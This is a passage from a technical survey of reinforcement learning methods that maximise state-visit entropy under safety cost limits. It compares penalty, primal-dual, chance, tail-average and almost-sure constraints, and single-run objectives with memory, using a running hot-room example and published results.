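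Ying and colleagues also present a version with zero violation. It aims for a slightly tighter budget, which leaves a margin to absorb the remaining error. This margin shrinks as the number of updates grows, and the optimality gap shrinks at the same rate as before. The policies are guaranteed to meet the budget only on average, so individual policies along the way can still exceed it.

In their own experiment, a simulated agent has to reach a target, avoid an unsafe region, and keep its visit distribution within a Euclidean distance of 0.2 from that of a demonstration. Two routes offer high reward, and the trained agent took the one closer to the demonstration. This experiment does not maximise entropy, so the evidence on how the method handles constrained entropy comes from Wolf and colleagues, who used it as a baseline for their own method.

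### A penalty that grows with the violation

The Policy Gradient Penalty method of Wolf and colleagues (PGP) has no multiplier to adjust. It maximises

H(d) − β · max(0, Σ c(s, a) · d(s, a) − b)²

The penalty is zero within the budget and grows with the square of the excess. The constant β stays fixed during training. At each update, PGP does the following:

1. It collects a batch of runs with the current policy and estimates the visit distribution d by counting, with later steps discounted. In continuous environments it fits a density model instead.
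2. It computes two pseudo-rewards for every state-action pair: −ln d(s, a) − 1 for the entropy, and −2β · excess · c(s, a) for the penalty.
3. It applies an ordinary policy-gradient step with the sum of the two, using the same batch.

The quantity 2β · excess takes the place of the multiplier, but it changes directly with the current policy's cost. A multiplier accumulates past violations and may keep rising or falling after the policy has changed, which caused the swings in the hot room.

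Using one batch throughout biases the estimate of the penalty's gradient. The gradient is the product of the excess and its slope, which both depend on the unknown visit distribution and are estimated from the same runs. Earlier penalty methods avoided this bias by taking extra samples or tracking estimates over time. Wolf and colleagues keep the single batch and prove that the bias shrinks with the square root of the batch size.

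Under a quadratic penalty, the best policy always exceeds the budget slightly, because the penalty's slope is zero at the budget and so doesn't offset the entropy gained from one more step in the hot room. With a budget of 5%, the best policy is in the hot room 5.7% of the time at β = 100 and 5.08% of the time at β = 1,000. A designer could correct for this by setting a lower budget. At β = 100, a nominal budget of 4.2% produces a share of 5%.

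To keep the violation below ε, β must therefore grow roughly as 1/ε. A larger β makes the objective steeper, so the method needs smaller steps and larger batches. Wolf and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, about 1/ε² updates with 1/ε⁴ runs each are enough for the final policy to have an expected entropy within ε of the optimum and an expected violation of at most ε. The primal-dual method lacks this guarantee. The total is about 1/ε⁶ runs, so halving ε multiplies the number of runs by 64. Wolf and colleagues think the batch size in the proof is larger than necessary, and their experiments support this.

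Methods that work directly on the visit distribution need far less data. Ying and colleagues cite one by Bai and colleagues that needs on the order of 1/ε² samples, but like solving the convex problem itself, it is practical only for small environments.

### The 2026 comparison

Wolf and colleagues compared PGP with the primal-dual method in a grid world and a continuous control task. The grid world is FrozenLake, in which the agent crosses a lake and pays a penalty for stepping into holes. In SafeCartpole, a pole hangs from a cart, and the cart may only move between fixed limits on the left and right. To cover the possible pole angles and speeds, the agent must swing the pole up within this narrow space. They tuned the primal-dual method before the comparison and examined the policies saved late in training:

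| Share of late policies that met the criterion | PGP | Primal-dual |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world: violation at most 0.1 | 97.2% | 65.3% |
| Grid world: violation at most 0.01 | 92.4% | 51.0% |
| SafeCartpole: violation at most 0.1 | 96.9% | 70.0% |
| SafeCartpole: violation at most 0.01 | 94.5% | 53.3% |
| SafeCartpole: swing-up for more than 1 step | 87.2% | 59.5% |
| SafeCartpole: swing-up for more than 60 steps | 86.1% | 41.6% |

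The primal-dual policies oscillated around the limit. Stopping training at an arbitrary late moment would have given about an even chance of a policy that exceeded the limit, allowing a tolerance of 0.01. PGP reduced that chance to about one in thirteen in the grid world and one in eighteen in SafeCartpole, which is still high for a serious hazard. In the grid world, PGP reached only slightly less entropy than an unconstrained agent.

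The percentages come from few independent trials. The grid-world figures cover 10,000 saved policies from only ten training runs, and successive policies from the same run are similar. The SafeCartpole figures cover 2,500 policies from five runs. The continuous task also lies outside the theory, which assumes finitely many states and actions. The main tests do not include CEM.

Once β was large enough to enforce the constraint, raising it further left PGP's final entropy almost unchanged and mainly slowed training. In the grid world, PGP converged in about 2,200 epochs with β = 0.005 and 10,000 with β = 100. A designer who does not know the right value can therefore choose a high one and lose only computing time.

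A third experiment replaced the cost limit with an imitation limit. The reference policy always steered a simulated point mass towards the centre of its environment, and PGP maximised entropy while keeping the KL divergence from that policy within a limit. The looser the limit, the more evenly the agent covered the space. A coverage-seeking agent tends to use whatever room its constraint leaves. In SafeCartpole, policies from later in training used nearly all the permitted room to swing the pole up faster.

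### Several agents under one limit

Coverage under a constraint has also helped teams of agents, though these agents also had a task to perform. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2024) adds a novelty bonus to a multi-agent algorithm with cost multipliers. The bonus is higher for observations that are rare in the current episode or far from their nearest neighbours. The cost limit can apply to each agent or to the whole team. A team limit makes sense for collisions, because one crash between two agents can make the whole team fail.

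In the first set of tests, simulated rovers had to observe points of interest in groups of three or four, and collisions incurred a cost. Over ten runs per method, the constrained teams earned about as much reward as an unconstrained team, with roughly half the collision cost. With more rovers, the team limit did better than individual limits. Aydeniz and colleagues then used six rovers to compare the novelty bonus with a policy-entropy bonus and with no bonus. Under a strict limit, the policy-entropy agents performed worst. They could not satisfy the constraint, so their multipliers kept growing. The agents without a bonus had slightly fewer collisions than those with the novelty bonus but did much worse at the task.

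In a second set of tests, three agents cooperated against a learning opponent, and some constrained agents without the novelty bonus avoided collisions by standing still. The SAC-λ agents were similarly timid in the tests of CEM. In both these experiments and those on CEM, randomness in the actions conflicted with a tight cost limit, while spreading out the visits conflicted with it much less. But the bonus used by Aydeniz and colleagues supports a task, so their results provide little evidence about agents whose only goal is coverage.

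Other work on entropy under constraints is sparse. Wolf and colleagues list a few related methods. One of these, by Tiboni and colleagues, uses entropy to vary the conditions in a robot simulator as widely as possible while limiting the chance of poor performance. Yang and Spaan suggest extending constrained exploration to agents that learn a set of distinct skills, but did not try it.

### The hazards in these tests

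All of these experiments ran in simulation, and the agents trained only for coverage had at most 56 state dimensions. In every environment, the designers had decided beforehand what counts as unsafe, and the agent received the cost as soon as it occurred. No test included a harmful state that carried no cost, such as the pit. The environment reset after every episode, so damage never carried over to the next.

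In the cost-limited tests, the limits applied to the average over many runs. In the building, a limit of 5 hot-room steps per run therefore lets the agent avoid the hot room in 95 runs out of 100 and spend all 100 steps there in each of the other five.

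## Limits on average cost, on the chance of harm, and on every run

A limit on average cost can allow a run spent entirely in the hot room. That is acceptable if heat only wastes some of the agent's battery, but not if ten hot steps in a row melt the agent. Researchers have three other kinds of limit for such cases, and each affects a coverage-seeking agent differently.

### Four kinds of limit

Let C be the total cost of a run. It varies from run to run because the policy, the environment or both are random. With a budget of B, the four limits are:

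- Expected-cost constraint: E[C] ≤ B
- Chance constraint: P(C > B) ≤ δ
- Tail-average constraint: CVaR_q(C) ≤ B
- Almost-sure constraint: P(C ≤ B) = 1

CVaR stands for conditional value at risk. It is the average cost of the worst runs, and q is the share of runs that count as the worst. With q = 0.05, the designer limits the average cost of the worst 5% of runs. The usual formula is

CVaR_q(C) = min over ν of ( ν + E[max(0, C − ν)] / q )

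The minimising ν is the cost that separates the worst runs from the rest.

An almost-sure constraint implies the other three. A tail-average constraint implies the expected-cost constraint, since the average cost of the worst runs is at least the average cost of all runs. It also implies the chance constraint with δ = q, because if more than a share q of the runs exceeded B, the average cost of the worst share q of runs would exceed B.

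Expected-cost and chance constraints do not imply each other. With a limit of 5 hot steps per run, an agent that takes 6 in five runs out of six and none in the sixth meets the limit on average but exceeds it in 83% of its runs. An agent that takes 5 hot steps in 95% of its runs and 100 in the rest satisfies a chance constraint with δ = 0.05, but its average is 9.75.

When the budget is zero and costs are never negative, the expected-cost, tail-average and almost-sure constraints are equivalent, because no run can offset a positive cost in another. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls expected-cost constraints "soft" because single runs can exceed them, and describes a zero budget as one way to make them hard. A chance constraint is still looser if it allows violations with a probability δ above zero.

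All four limits also agree when every run has the same cost. Runs in a deterministic environment can still differ in cost, because they may start in different states. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained agents to balance a double pendulum under a limit on average cost. The agents learned to pursue the task from some starting positions and to keep the cost low from others. They met the limit on average, but their costs varied widely between runs.

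### Three policies with the same visits

Suppose the agent in the building with the hot room may start in any room and has a budget of 5 hot steps per run. Policy A spends exactly 5 steps in the hot room in every run. Policy B spends all of one run in 20 there and never enters it in the others. A memoryless policy picks each room independently, choosing the hot room with probability 5%. All three divide the rest of their time evenly among the plain rooms.

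| | Policy A | Policy B | Memoryless policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled state entropy | 1.515 | 1.515 | 1.515 |
| Average hot steps per run | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Share of runs with more than 5 hot steps | 0 | 5% | 38% |
| Average hot steps in the worst 5% of runs | 5 | 100 | 9.9 |
| Most hot steps possible in a run | 5 | 100 | 100 |

The three policies have the same pooled visit distribution, which determines both the pooled entropy and the expected cost. A is therefore no better than B under the constrained problem of the previous sections, and an algorithm that solves it may return either. Their entropies within a single run differ, but the pooled objective does not measure this difference.

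Chance and tail-average constraints also rank the policies differently, because a chance constraint limits how often runs go over budget but not how far over they go. B satisfies a chance constraint with δ = 0.05, while the memoryless policy violates it by a wide margin. If the designer instead limits the worst 5% of runs to an average of 10 hot steps, the memoryless policy satisfies the constraint and B does not.

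Suppose the designer replaces the limit on the average with the chance constraint P(C > 5) ≤ 0.05. A coverage-seeking agent can then spend 5 steps in the hot room in 95% of runs and all 100 steps there in the other 5%. This raises its average to 9.75 hot steps and its pooled entropy to 1.571, the maximum under this constraint. Once a run has exceeded 5 hot steps, further hot steps don't affect the constraint, so the best policy stays in the hot room to the end.

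The almost-sure constraint does not reduce entropy in this example, because policy A already achieves the highest entropy that a limit on the average permits. It reduces coverage when a single visit costs more than the budget. In the earlier case where a hot step costs 100, an agent with a limit on the average still enters the room once in 20 runs, while an agent with an almost-sure limit can never enter. The second agent's entropy is only 0.004 nats lower, because the first rarely uses the room. One almost-sure budget can therefore exclude a severe hazard and still allow some time in a mild one, whereas a limit on the average needs two constraints to do this.

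### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Memoryless policies, which depend only on the current state, are enough for an expected-cost constraint but not for an almost-sure one. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, prove this with an environment that has one state and two actions. Going left earns a reward of 1, does one unit of damage and leaves the agent where it is. Going right ends the run. If the agent may take at most five units of damage, the best policy goes left five times and then right. A memoryless policy that goes left with any positive probability will sometimes go left more than five times, so the only memoryless policy within the limit goes right at once and earns nothing.

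The agent needs to remember only how much budget it has left, not the whole run. Castellano and colleagues therefore add the remaining budget to the state, along with a flag that switches on when the agent exceeds the budget. The expected value of the flag at the end of the run is the probability of exceeding the budget. Requiring this probability to be zero gives the almost-sure constraint, and requiring it to be at most δ gives the chance constraint. Both constraints limit an expected cost in the larger environment, so they are linear in its visit distribution.

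The convex method for maximum entropy still applies, but the problem is larger. With budget levels from 0 to 5, the five rooms become 30 states, plus those in which the flag is on. The entropy should still measure the spread over rooms. If it measured the spread over all 30 states, an agent could gain up to ln 6 = 1.79 nats by using up its budget in stages, even if the costly steps led it to no new room.

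A flag also works for a bad state that the agent should never enter. The cost is 1 for the first entry in a run and 0 afterwards, so the expected cost is the probability of ever entering. With a limit of 1% on the hot room, the agent enters in one run out of 100 and stays for all 100 steps, which gives an entropy of 1.428. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) avoids the flag by assigning a cost to every unsafe step. The probability of at least one unsafe step is never higher than the expected number of such steps, so keeping that number at or below 0.01 also keeps the probability at or below 1%. This is much stricter than necessary for a hazard the agent can stay in. It allows an average of one hot step per 100 runs instead of 100 hot steps, and the entropy falls to 1.387, barely above the 1.386 of the plain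 rooms.

In larger environments an algorithm cannot list every combination of state and budget. The method of Sootla and colleagues, Sauté RL (from "safety augmented"), is a wrapper around the environment that works with standard learning algorithms:

1. At the start of a run, the wrapper sets the remaining budget z to B.
2. After each step it subtracts the cost from z and shows z to the agent as part of the state.
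3. Once z falls below zero, it replaces the reward at every later step with a fixed penalty.

With an infinite penalty, an optimal policy for the wrapped environment is also optimal under the almost-sure constraint, provided that some policy can satisfy that constraint. In practice the penalty is finite, and the guarantee holds only as the penalty tends to infinity. Letting the agent see its remaining budget, z, matters as much as the penalty. In the double-pendulum test, an agent that could not see z left much of its budget unused and did markedly worse at the task.

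Sootla and colleagues designed the wrapper for rewards that add up over a run. It could work with an entropy objective if the pseudo-reward serves as the reward and is recomputed as the visits change. But unless the entropy is smoothed, no finite penalty would keep the agent out of a room it can enter only by breaking the limit, just as no finite multiplier keeps it out of the hot room under a zero budget.

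### Which actions the agent can still take

Castellano and colleagues also show how to find out in advance which actions are compatible with an almost-sure limit. For each state and action they compute the smallest remaining budget with which the agent can take the action and still be certain of staying within the limit:

k(s, a) = max over possible next states s' of ( damage(s, a, s') + min over a' of k(s', a') )

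Here damage(s, a, s') is 1 if that move can cause damage and 0 otherwise. The calculation starts with k = 0 everywhere and applies the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. An agent with remaining budget z may then take any action with k(s, a) ≤ z. If every action in a state needs more than the total budget, that state is removed, and a coverage-seeking agent spreads its visits over the remaining states.

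Taking the maximum over possible next states treats a small chance of harm as a certainty. Suppose one of the four plain rooms has a slippery floor, where the agent has a 1% chance at each step of sliding into the hot room. With an almost-sure budget of zero, the agent can never use the slippery room, so its maximum entropy falls from ln 4 = 1.386 to ln 3 = 1.099. An expected-cost budget of 0.25 steps per run would be enough for the agent to spend the full 25 steps there. With an almost-sure budget of 1, the agent can use the room until it first slides, but not again during that run.

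Using budget is therefore itself irreversible. If an agent with a budget of 1 can reach some harmless rooms only through the hot room, it can cross once but not return. It must then stay on the far side until the run ends, so it can cover both sides evenly only over many runs.

Computing k requires knowing which transitions can happen but not how likely they are. Castellano and colleagues show that sampling each state-action pair (1/m) · ln(2S²A/δ) times is enough, where m is the smallest non-zero transition probability and δ is here the chance of missing a transition. With five rooms, five actions, m = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 852 samples per pair. But the method assumes a simulator that can start from any state and try any action, including harmful ones.

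These calculations do not use a reward, so they suit an agent that has none. *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) had already proposed learning the unsafe state-action pairs separately and combining the result with ordinary algorithms such as Q-learning. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) shows that an agent can identify all the feasible policies in finite expected time.

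If the designer already knows which actions are unsafe, the agent can mask them. *GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a given rule that marks each action in each state as allowed or forbidden. The learning policy proposes an action, and a guard replaces it with the nearest allowed one before the agent acts. Masking solves the problem that softmax policies have with a zero budget, because the agent never executes a forbidden action. But masking does not look ahead. A rule that forbids entering the hot room still lets the agent step onto the slippery floor, unless the designer derives the rule from a calculation like the one for k.

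Replacing an action with the nearest allowed one can also distort coverage. Suppose an agent picks a speed uniformly at random between 0 and 1, but only speeds up to 0.6 are allowed. The guard turns 40% of its choices into exactly 0.6. If the agent instead drew only from the allowed speeds, it would spread its choices evenly between 0 and 0.6. Cai and colleagues use the nearest allowed action when the agent acts but draw only from allowed actions when estimating the value of future states, so the estimates describe a slightly different policy from the one that runs.

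*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) tracks the cost of the current run but in general guarantees a limit only on the average cost. Before each step, the method adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost a known safe policy would incur from there. If the total would reach the budget, the safe policy takes over. This caps the cost of every run if the safe policy never incurs any cost, as in the plain rooms, but single runs can still exceed the budget if the safe policy's cost is random.

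### Tests of the different limits

Sootla and colleagues compared the limits on simulated robots, including a robot arm (Reacher) and a simple wheeled robot (Point). Both had to reach a target while avoiding an unsafe region. The budgets were 10 for Reacher and 20 for Point. All the agents used variants of the learning algorithm TRPO. The table gives costs per run during training. The 99% column, for example, gives the cost that 99% of runs did not exceed.

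| Limit | Reacher: average | Reacher: 99% | Point: average | Point: 90% | Point: 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.15 | 19.36 | 16.18 | 52.00 | 55.08 |
| Average cost (CPO) | 9.95 | 13.18 | 17.92 | 52.00 | 58.04 |
| Average cost (multiplier) | 6.44 | 14.85 | 19.21 | 52.00 | 55.05 |
| Average of the worst 1% of runs | 7.81 | 17.41 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 33.02 |
| Every run (Sauté RL) | 4.51 | 9.12 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

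In the Point environment, the agent trained without a limit had an average cost below the budget, but at least a tenth of its runs cost 52 or more. A limit on average cost therefore gave the other agents no incentive to change their behavior. Sauté RL was the only method whose 99% figure stayed within the budget in both environments, and it lost little reward, scoring 2.77 in Point against 2.89 without a limit. However, Sootla and colleagues report that a few runs exceeded the budget in separate tests of the trained Point agents, so the policies did not fully meet the theoretical guarantee.

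The tail-average constraint worked poorly on Reacher, where its worst runs had nearly as high a cost as the worst runs without a limit. Sootla and colleagues note that none of the methods with multipliers converged there, so this result reflects the training more than the constraint.

Unused budget would matter more for coverage than it did for these tasks. Sauté RL used about 1% of its budget in Point but more than 90% in the double-pendulum test, where its average cost was about 38 out of 40. A coverage-seeking agent as cautious as the one in Point would hardly visit the hazardous region.

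Castellano and colleagues compared the limits in their one-state environment, where exact solutions are possible. The policy with an almost-sure limit took exactly five units of damage in every run. When the limit of five applied to average damage, the best memoryless policy went left with probability 5/6 each time. This implies that it takes no damage in a sixth of its runs and more than five units in about a third.

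Rabiei and colleagues tested a chance constraint on a simulated quadrotor, which they trained on a simplified model and then flew in a more complete one. The quadrotor had to stay on one side of a line, with at most a 2.5% chance of failure. In tests from 100 starting positions for each controller setting, it crossed the line only when the controller was slow and poorly damped. Their proof requires the expected number of unsafe steps per run to stay below 0.025. But in training they divided that number by the length of the run, which makes the limit far looser, so the proof does not explain the good results.

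All these agents were trained to do a task. Cai and colleagues came closest to testing coverage. Their agents learned Atari games with a reward plus a bonus for policy entropy, and they also measured how evenly the agents visited the states of the game. The agent with the guard covered more states, and more evenly, than agents with three other safety methods, and its coverage came close to that of an agent without restrictions. In tests after training, it typically went 9,634 steps before its first violation, against 4,156 for the best alternative, so the guard did not prevent everything that the tests counted as unsafe. The result suggests that masking leaves room for broad exploration, but none of these experiments trained an agent to maximise state entropy under a chance, tail-average or almost-sure constraint.

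*Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (Tiboni and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that maximises the entropy of a simulator's physical settings, rather than of states, under a chance constraint. The method stops adding variety to the settings when more would push the policy's probability of success below a chosen level. Lowering the required success rate sometimes produced a policy that coped better with new conditions, because it had trained on a wider range of them.

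## When the agent gets only one run

Policy A spends 5 steps of every run in the hot room, while policy B spends one run in 20 entirely there. Over thousands of runs, they cover the building equally well. But an operator who sends a robot into a real building may get only one run, and under policy B that run covers either four rooms or only the hot room.

### Entropy within a run

Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, measure coverage one run at a time. Let d_h(s) be the share of its steps that run h spends in state s. The pooled objective averages these shares over all runs and then takes the entropy. The single-run objective takes the entropy of each run and then averages:

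- Pooled: H(E[d_h])
- Single-run: E[H(d_h)]

Because entropy is concave, the single-run value never exceeds the pooled one. They are equal only if every run has the same shares.

Policy A has an entropy of 1.515 in every run, the same as its pooled entropy. Policy B has an entropy of 1.386 in 19 runs out of 20 and zero in the other, for an average of 1.317. The memoryless policy, which picks each room independently, averages about 1.495 because its visits are slightly uneven by chance.

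The gap closes as the number of runs grows. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, study the intermediate cases, where entropy is computed from the visits pooled over n runs. Policy B scores 1.317 for one run and about 1.49 for 20 runs, and approaches 1.515 after that. They prove that, for any objective whose slope is bounded, the loss from using the pooled optimum when there are only n runs is at most proportional to T · √(S/n), apart from a logarithm. The smoothed entropy meets this condition, but the exact entropy does not. The constants are so large that the bound is of little use in small cases. For one run in the five-room building, with σ = 0.001, the bound is about 26,000 nats, although no policy can lose more than 1.609.

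Their experiments give better evidence that the gap matters. In an environment with three states and runs of six steps, the policy optimised for a single run always visited the states equally often. The policy optimised for pooled runs randomised in all three states, so some of its runs were uneven. They found similar gaps for imitation and for a risk-averse investment task.

Ordinary rewards and costs do not have this problem, because their expected totals per run are the same whether the agent gets one run or a million. Moving to the single-run objective therefore changes the entropy in the constrained problem but not the limit on average cost.

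### Why memory helps

Memoryless policies are enough for the pooled objective, but Mutti and colleagues use a simple case to show why they can fall short within a single run. An agent starts in a hallway between two wings of equal size, and its run is just long enough to sweep both. A memoryless policy that tosses a coin whenever it is in the hallway covers the wings evenly over many runs, but half of its runs sweep the same wing twice. Leaving the hallway out of the count, those runs have ln 2 = 0.693 less entropy, an average loss of 0.347 across all runs. An agent that remembers which wing it has swept can always sweep the other one next, so it avoids this loss.

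Their main theorem is that some deterministic policy with memory always maximizes the expected entropy of a single run. The proof builds a larger environment in which each state is a whole history of the original one. The agent receives a reward only at the last step, equal to the entropy of the finished run. This is an ordinary MDP with a fixed reward, so it has a deterministic optimal policy. Because each state is a history, that policy is a deterministic policy with memory in the original environment. Choosing actions at random, which the pooled objective often requires, therefore has no benefit here.

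The same paper shows when a memoryless policy must fall short. Suppose the agent can reach a state by several histories, and the best next action depends on which one it was. A memoryless policy has to use the same action probabilities after all of them. If it picks the right action with probability p, its expected loss from that point is at least

(1 − p) · (H* − H₂)

where H* is the best entropy the run can still achieve and H₂ is the best among the continuations that fall short of it. The loss is zero only if p = 1. The proof also shows how much the best memoryless policy has to randomise: the variance of its choice equals the variance of the best action across the histories.

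"Memoryless" here includes policies that use a clock. In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, a clock is enough. The agent in the hallway could go left at the start and right halfway through the run. But if a door sometimes sticks, the agent may be in the hallway at the same step after different histories, and it cannot tell from the clock which wing it has yet to visit.

Mutti and colleagues compared optimal policies with and without memory in two three-state environments. In an abstract form of the hallway, the policy with memory always found the best path, and it only needed to remember the last two states. In River Swim, random transitions make one end of a chain hard to reach. Both policies reached that end equally well, but only the one with memory then evened out its visits to the other states. Any memory shorter than the full run lowered the entropy in River Swim.

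### How hard the best policy is to find

Standard methods can solve the environment of histories, but five rooms and 100 steps already give 5¹⁰⁰ histories, about 8 × 10⁶⁹. A cleverer method might avoid listing them, so the size alone does not prove that the problem is hard. Mutti and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their proof uses planning for agents that see only part of their state, such as an agent whose reward depends on its history but which sees only its current room. Deciding whether such an agent can earn any reward at all is at least as hard as 3SAT, the standard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula.

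*Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) gives a shorter proof for discounted visits. It starts from the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a target k. The agent passes through one state per number and chooses whether to include that number. The objective is the squared difference between the sum of the included numbers and k, so its minimum is zero exactly when some of the numbers add up to k. This proof shows that single-run problems are hard for the general class of smooth convex objectives, but it uses squared error rather than entropy, so the result for entropy still depends on the longer proof.

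Small cases can still be solvable even though the problem is hard in the worst case. The entropy of a finished run depends on how often the agent visited each room, not on the order, so the agent needs to track only its current room and a tally of visits. After 100 steps, there are about 4.6 million possible tallies for five rooms, which a computer can handle, but about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 16 rooms.

### What a price does within one run

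The single-run objective also changes how an agent responds to a penalty on hazards. Under the pooled objective, no finite penalty keeps the agent out of the hot room, because it can enter in as few runs as it likes. Within one run, the smallest nonzero share of time it can spend there is one step out of 100. Starting from 25 steps in each plain room, the first hot step raises the entropy from 1.386 to 1.428, a gain of 0.042 nats. The next four steps add 0.028, 0.023, 0.019 and 0.017.

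A single-run agent therefore takes no hot steps when the penalty is above 0.042 nats per hot step. At a penalty of 0.025, it takes two. The earlier multiplier μ applies to shares of the run, so 0.042 per step corresponds to μ = 4.2. At that penalty, the pooled agent still takes about 37 hot steps in every 100 runs.

For a run of T steps and n plain rooms, the first step in a new room adds about (ln(T/n) + 1)/T to the entropy. In a run of 1,000 steps, this is 0.0065 per step, or μ = 6.5. The multiplier needed grows with the logarithm of the run length, so run length has much the same effect as the smoothing constant σ, but it is determined by the deployment, while σ is a numerical setting.

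The penalty of 0.042 applies only if the hot room leads nowhere. If one hot step is the only way to reach four more plain rooms, crossing raises the entropy of the run from 1.386 to 2.114, and the designer would need a penalty above 0.73.

Under a limit on hot steps, the agent still takes them wherever they add coverage, unlike under a fixed penalty for each one. If the limit is an average of 5 per run, the best single-run policy takes 5 in every run, as policy A does. Each further hot step adds less coverage than the one before, so the agent gains nothing by taking fewer in some runs and more in others. The single-run objective therefore rules out policy B, even though the limit on the average allows it.

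It can also exclude the worse of two hazards. Suppose the building has a second hazard that costs 3 per step and the budget is still 5. The pooled optimum spends about one step there in every six runs, while the best single-run policy never enters. One step there would add about 0.042 nats but use up the budget for three hot steps, and the policy's last three hot steps add 0.059 nats.

### Planning and learning with a memory

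Santos and colleagues avoid computing a policy for every tally. Their agent plans as it goes, using Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind many game-playing programs:

1. The agent keeps a running tally of its visits, with later steps discounted.
2. Before each step, it simulates many possible continuations from its current state and tally, and scores each finished run by the objective. It gives more simulations to actions that have scored well.
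3. It takes the best action, updates the tally and searches again from the new state.

With enough simulations, the search finds the best action. Santos and colleagues ran 4,000 simulations per step, with γ = 0.9, and compared the results with a random policy and with the exact pooled optimum. They tested on a small environment of their own and three standard ones: FrozenLake, Taxi (a cab that moves around a grid) and MountainCar, whose positions and speeds they divided into a 10 × 10 grid. The table shows the single-run score for state-action coverage, averaged over ten runs. Scores range from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

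| Environment | Random policy | Pooled optimum | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test environment | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| FrozenLake | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Taxi | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| MountainCar | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

In the three larger environments, the pooled optimum was barely better than acting at random. The discount explains part of the poor scores. With γ = 0.9, even if an agent reaches a new state-action pair at every step, the entropy of its discounted visits is only 3.25 nats, about the same as visiting 26 pairs equally often. Taxi has 3,000 pairs. If the scale measures the shortfall as a fraction of the maximum entropy, ln 3,000, the best possible score in Taxi is 0.59, which the search achieved. The same calculation gives 0.43 for MountainCar, where the search did not reach the best possible score.

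The method needs a simulator of the environment, and the tally becomes unwieldy in large environments. For a robot entering an unknown building, the simulator is the harder requirement to meet.

Jain, Lehnert and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum State Entropy Exploration using Predecessor and Successor Representations*, learn to explore without one. Their agent combines two vectors with one entry per state. The predecessor representation η is the tally of past visits. The successor representation ψ is a prediction of the visits still to come after a given action, which a recurrent neural network learns from experience. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

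H(η + ψ)

In the hallway, η shows that the agent has already visited the left wing, and ψ for "go right" predicts visits to the right wing, so "go right" scores higher.

In Jain and colleagues' comparison over five random seeds, this method achieved 20–50% more entropy within a run than the memoryless algorithm of Hazan and colleagues. In two grid worlds with several rooms, the memoryless agent saw only 50–60% of the states in one run, while the agent with memory saw them all. With two simulated robot arms, the agent with memory covered close to 90% of the space, while the memoryless agent covered about 50% with one arm and 40% with the other. The comparison is better evidence for memory than for these particular representations, because the main baseline had no memory.

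The formula also has a weakness in random environments. ψ averages over possible futures, so the method computes the entropy of the expected visits, not the expected entropy. If an action leads to the left or right wing with equal probability, the method scores it as if the run would cover half of each. The pooled objective has the same error, but here it affects only the rest of the current run.

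### Bad runs behind a good average

The single-run objective is still an average over runs, and an agent deployed once gets only one of them. B's average of 1.317 looks close to the 1.386 of the plain rooms, but no run of B has an entropy near 1.317. Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, replace the average with the entropic risk measure, which gives bad runs more weight. For a loss z, here the negative of the run's entropy, it is

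ERM_β(z) = (1/β) · ln E[exp(β · z)]

As β approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average, and for large β it depends mostly on the worst runs. Policy A scores the equivalent of 1.515 nats at every β. Policy B scores 1.317 near β = 0, 1.247 at β = 1 and 0.300 at β = 10.

Their main example is a robot with three rooms to explore, where trying to enter the third may damage it beyond repair. A risk-neutral robot may take that risk to visit the rooms more evenly, whereas a sufficiently risk-averse one moves back and forth between the two safe rooms. They solve such problems with a version of the same tree search. In a 10 × 10 grid, some squares were difficult terrain where the agent could get stuck. Over 128 runs per setting, the nearly risk-neutral agent had an average score of 0.167 and a worst score of 0.93 (lower is better). With β = 1,000, the average worsened to 0.30 but the worst score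 improved to 0.48. The cautious agent avoided the difficult terrain, though the designers had put no penalty on it.

It did so only because getting stuck reduces coverage. Visiting the hot room doesn't reduce coverage. An agent that spends 20 steps in each of the five rooms has an entropy of 1.609 in every run. There is no variation for a risk measure to penalise, so the agent chooses those 20 hot steps at any β. An agent that does this in a quarter of its runs and stays in the plain rooms otherwise has its highest entropy in the runs that do the damage. Risk aversion about coverage therefore cannot replace a limit on cost.

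The same idea applies when the uncertainty is about the environment. *Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning in Multiple Environments* (Mutti, Mancassola and Restelli, 2021) trains one exploring policy on environments drawn at random from a class. It maximises the average entropy over the worst cases, because maximising the overall average would neglect rare or difficult environments, and the agent's later task may be in one of these. If a policy covers four rooms evenly in 19 buildings out of 20 and gets stuck in the first room of the other, its average entropy is again 1.317, but its average over the worst 5% is zero.

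### A cost limit on a single run

No published method appears to combine the single-run objective with a cost limit. Jain and colleagues mention safe reinforcement learning only as a possible application, and note that open-ended exploration would require safety mechanisms even during training.

The combination looks feasible for small environments. A single-run planner already counts visits, and without discounting, these counts also give the cost so far. The tree search could therefore discard any action that might take the run over budget, using the minimum budgets that Castellano and colleagues compute for each action.

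An agent that gets only one run needs a limit of this kind, because a limit on average cost averages over runs that will never take place. With an average budget of 5 and a hot step that costs 100, the best single-run policy has a 5% chance of incurring 20 times the budget, for an average gain of 0.002 nats.

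## Exploring an unknown environment within a cost limit, and the data it takes

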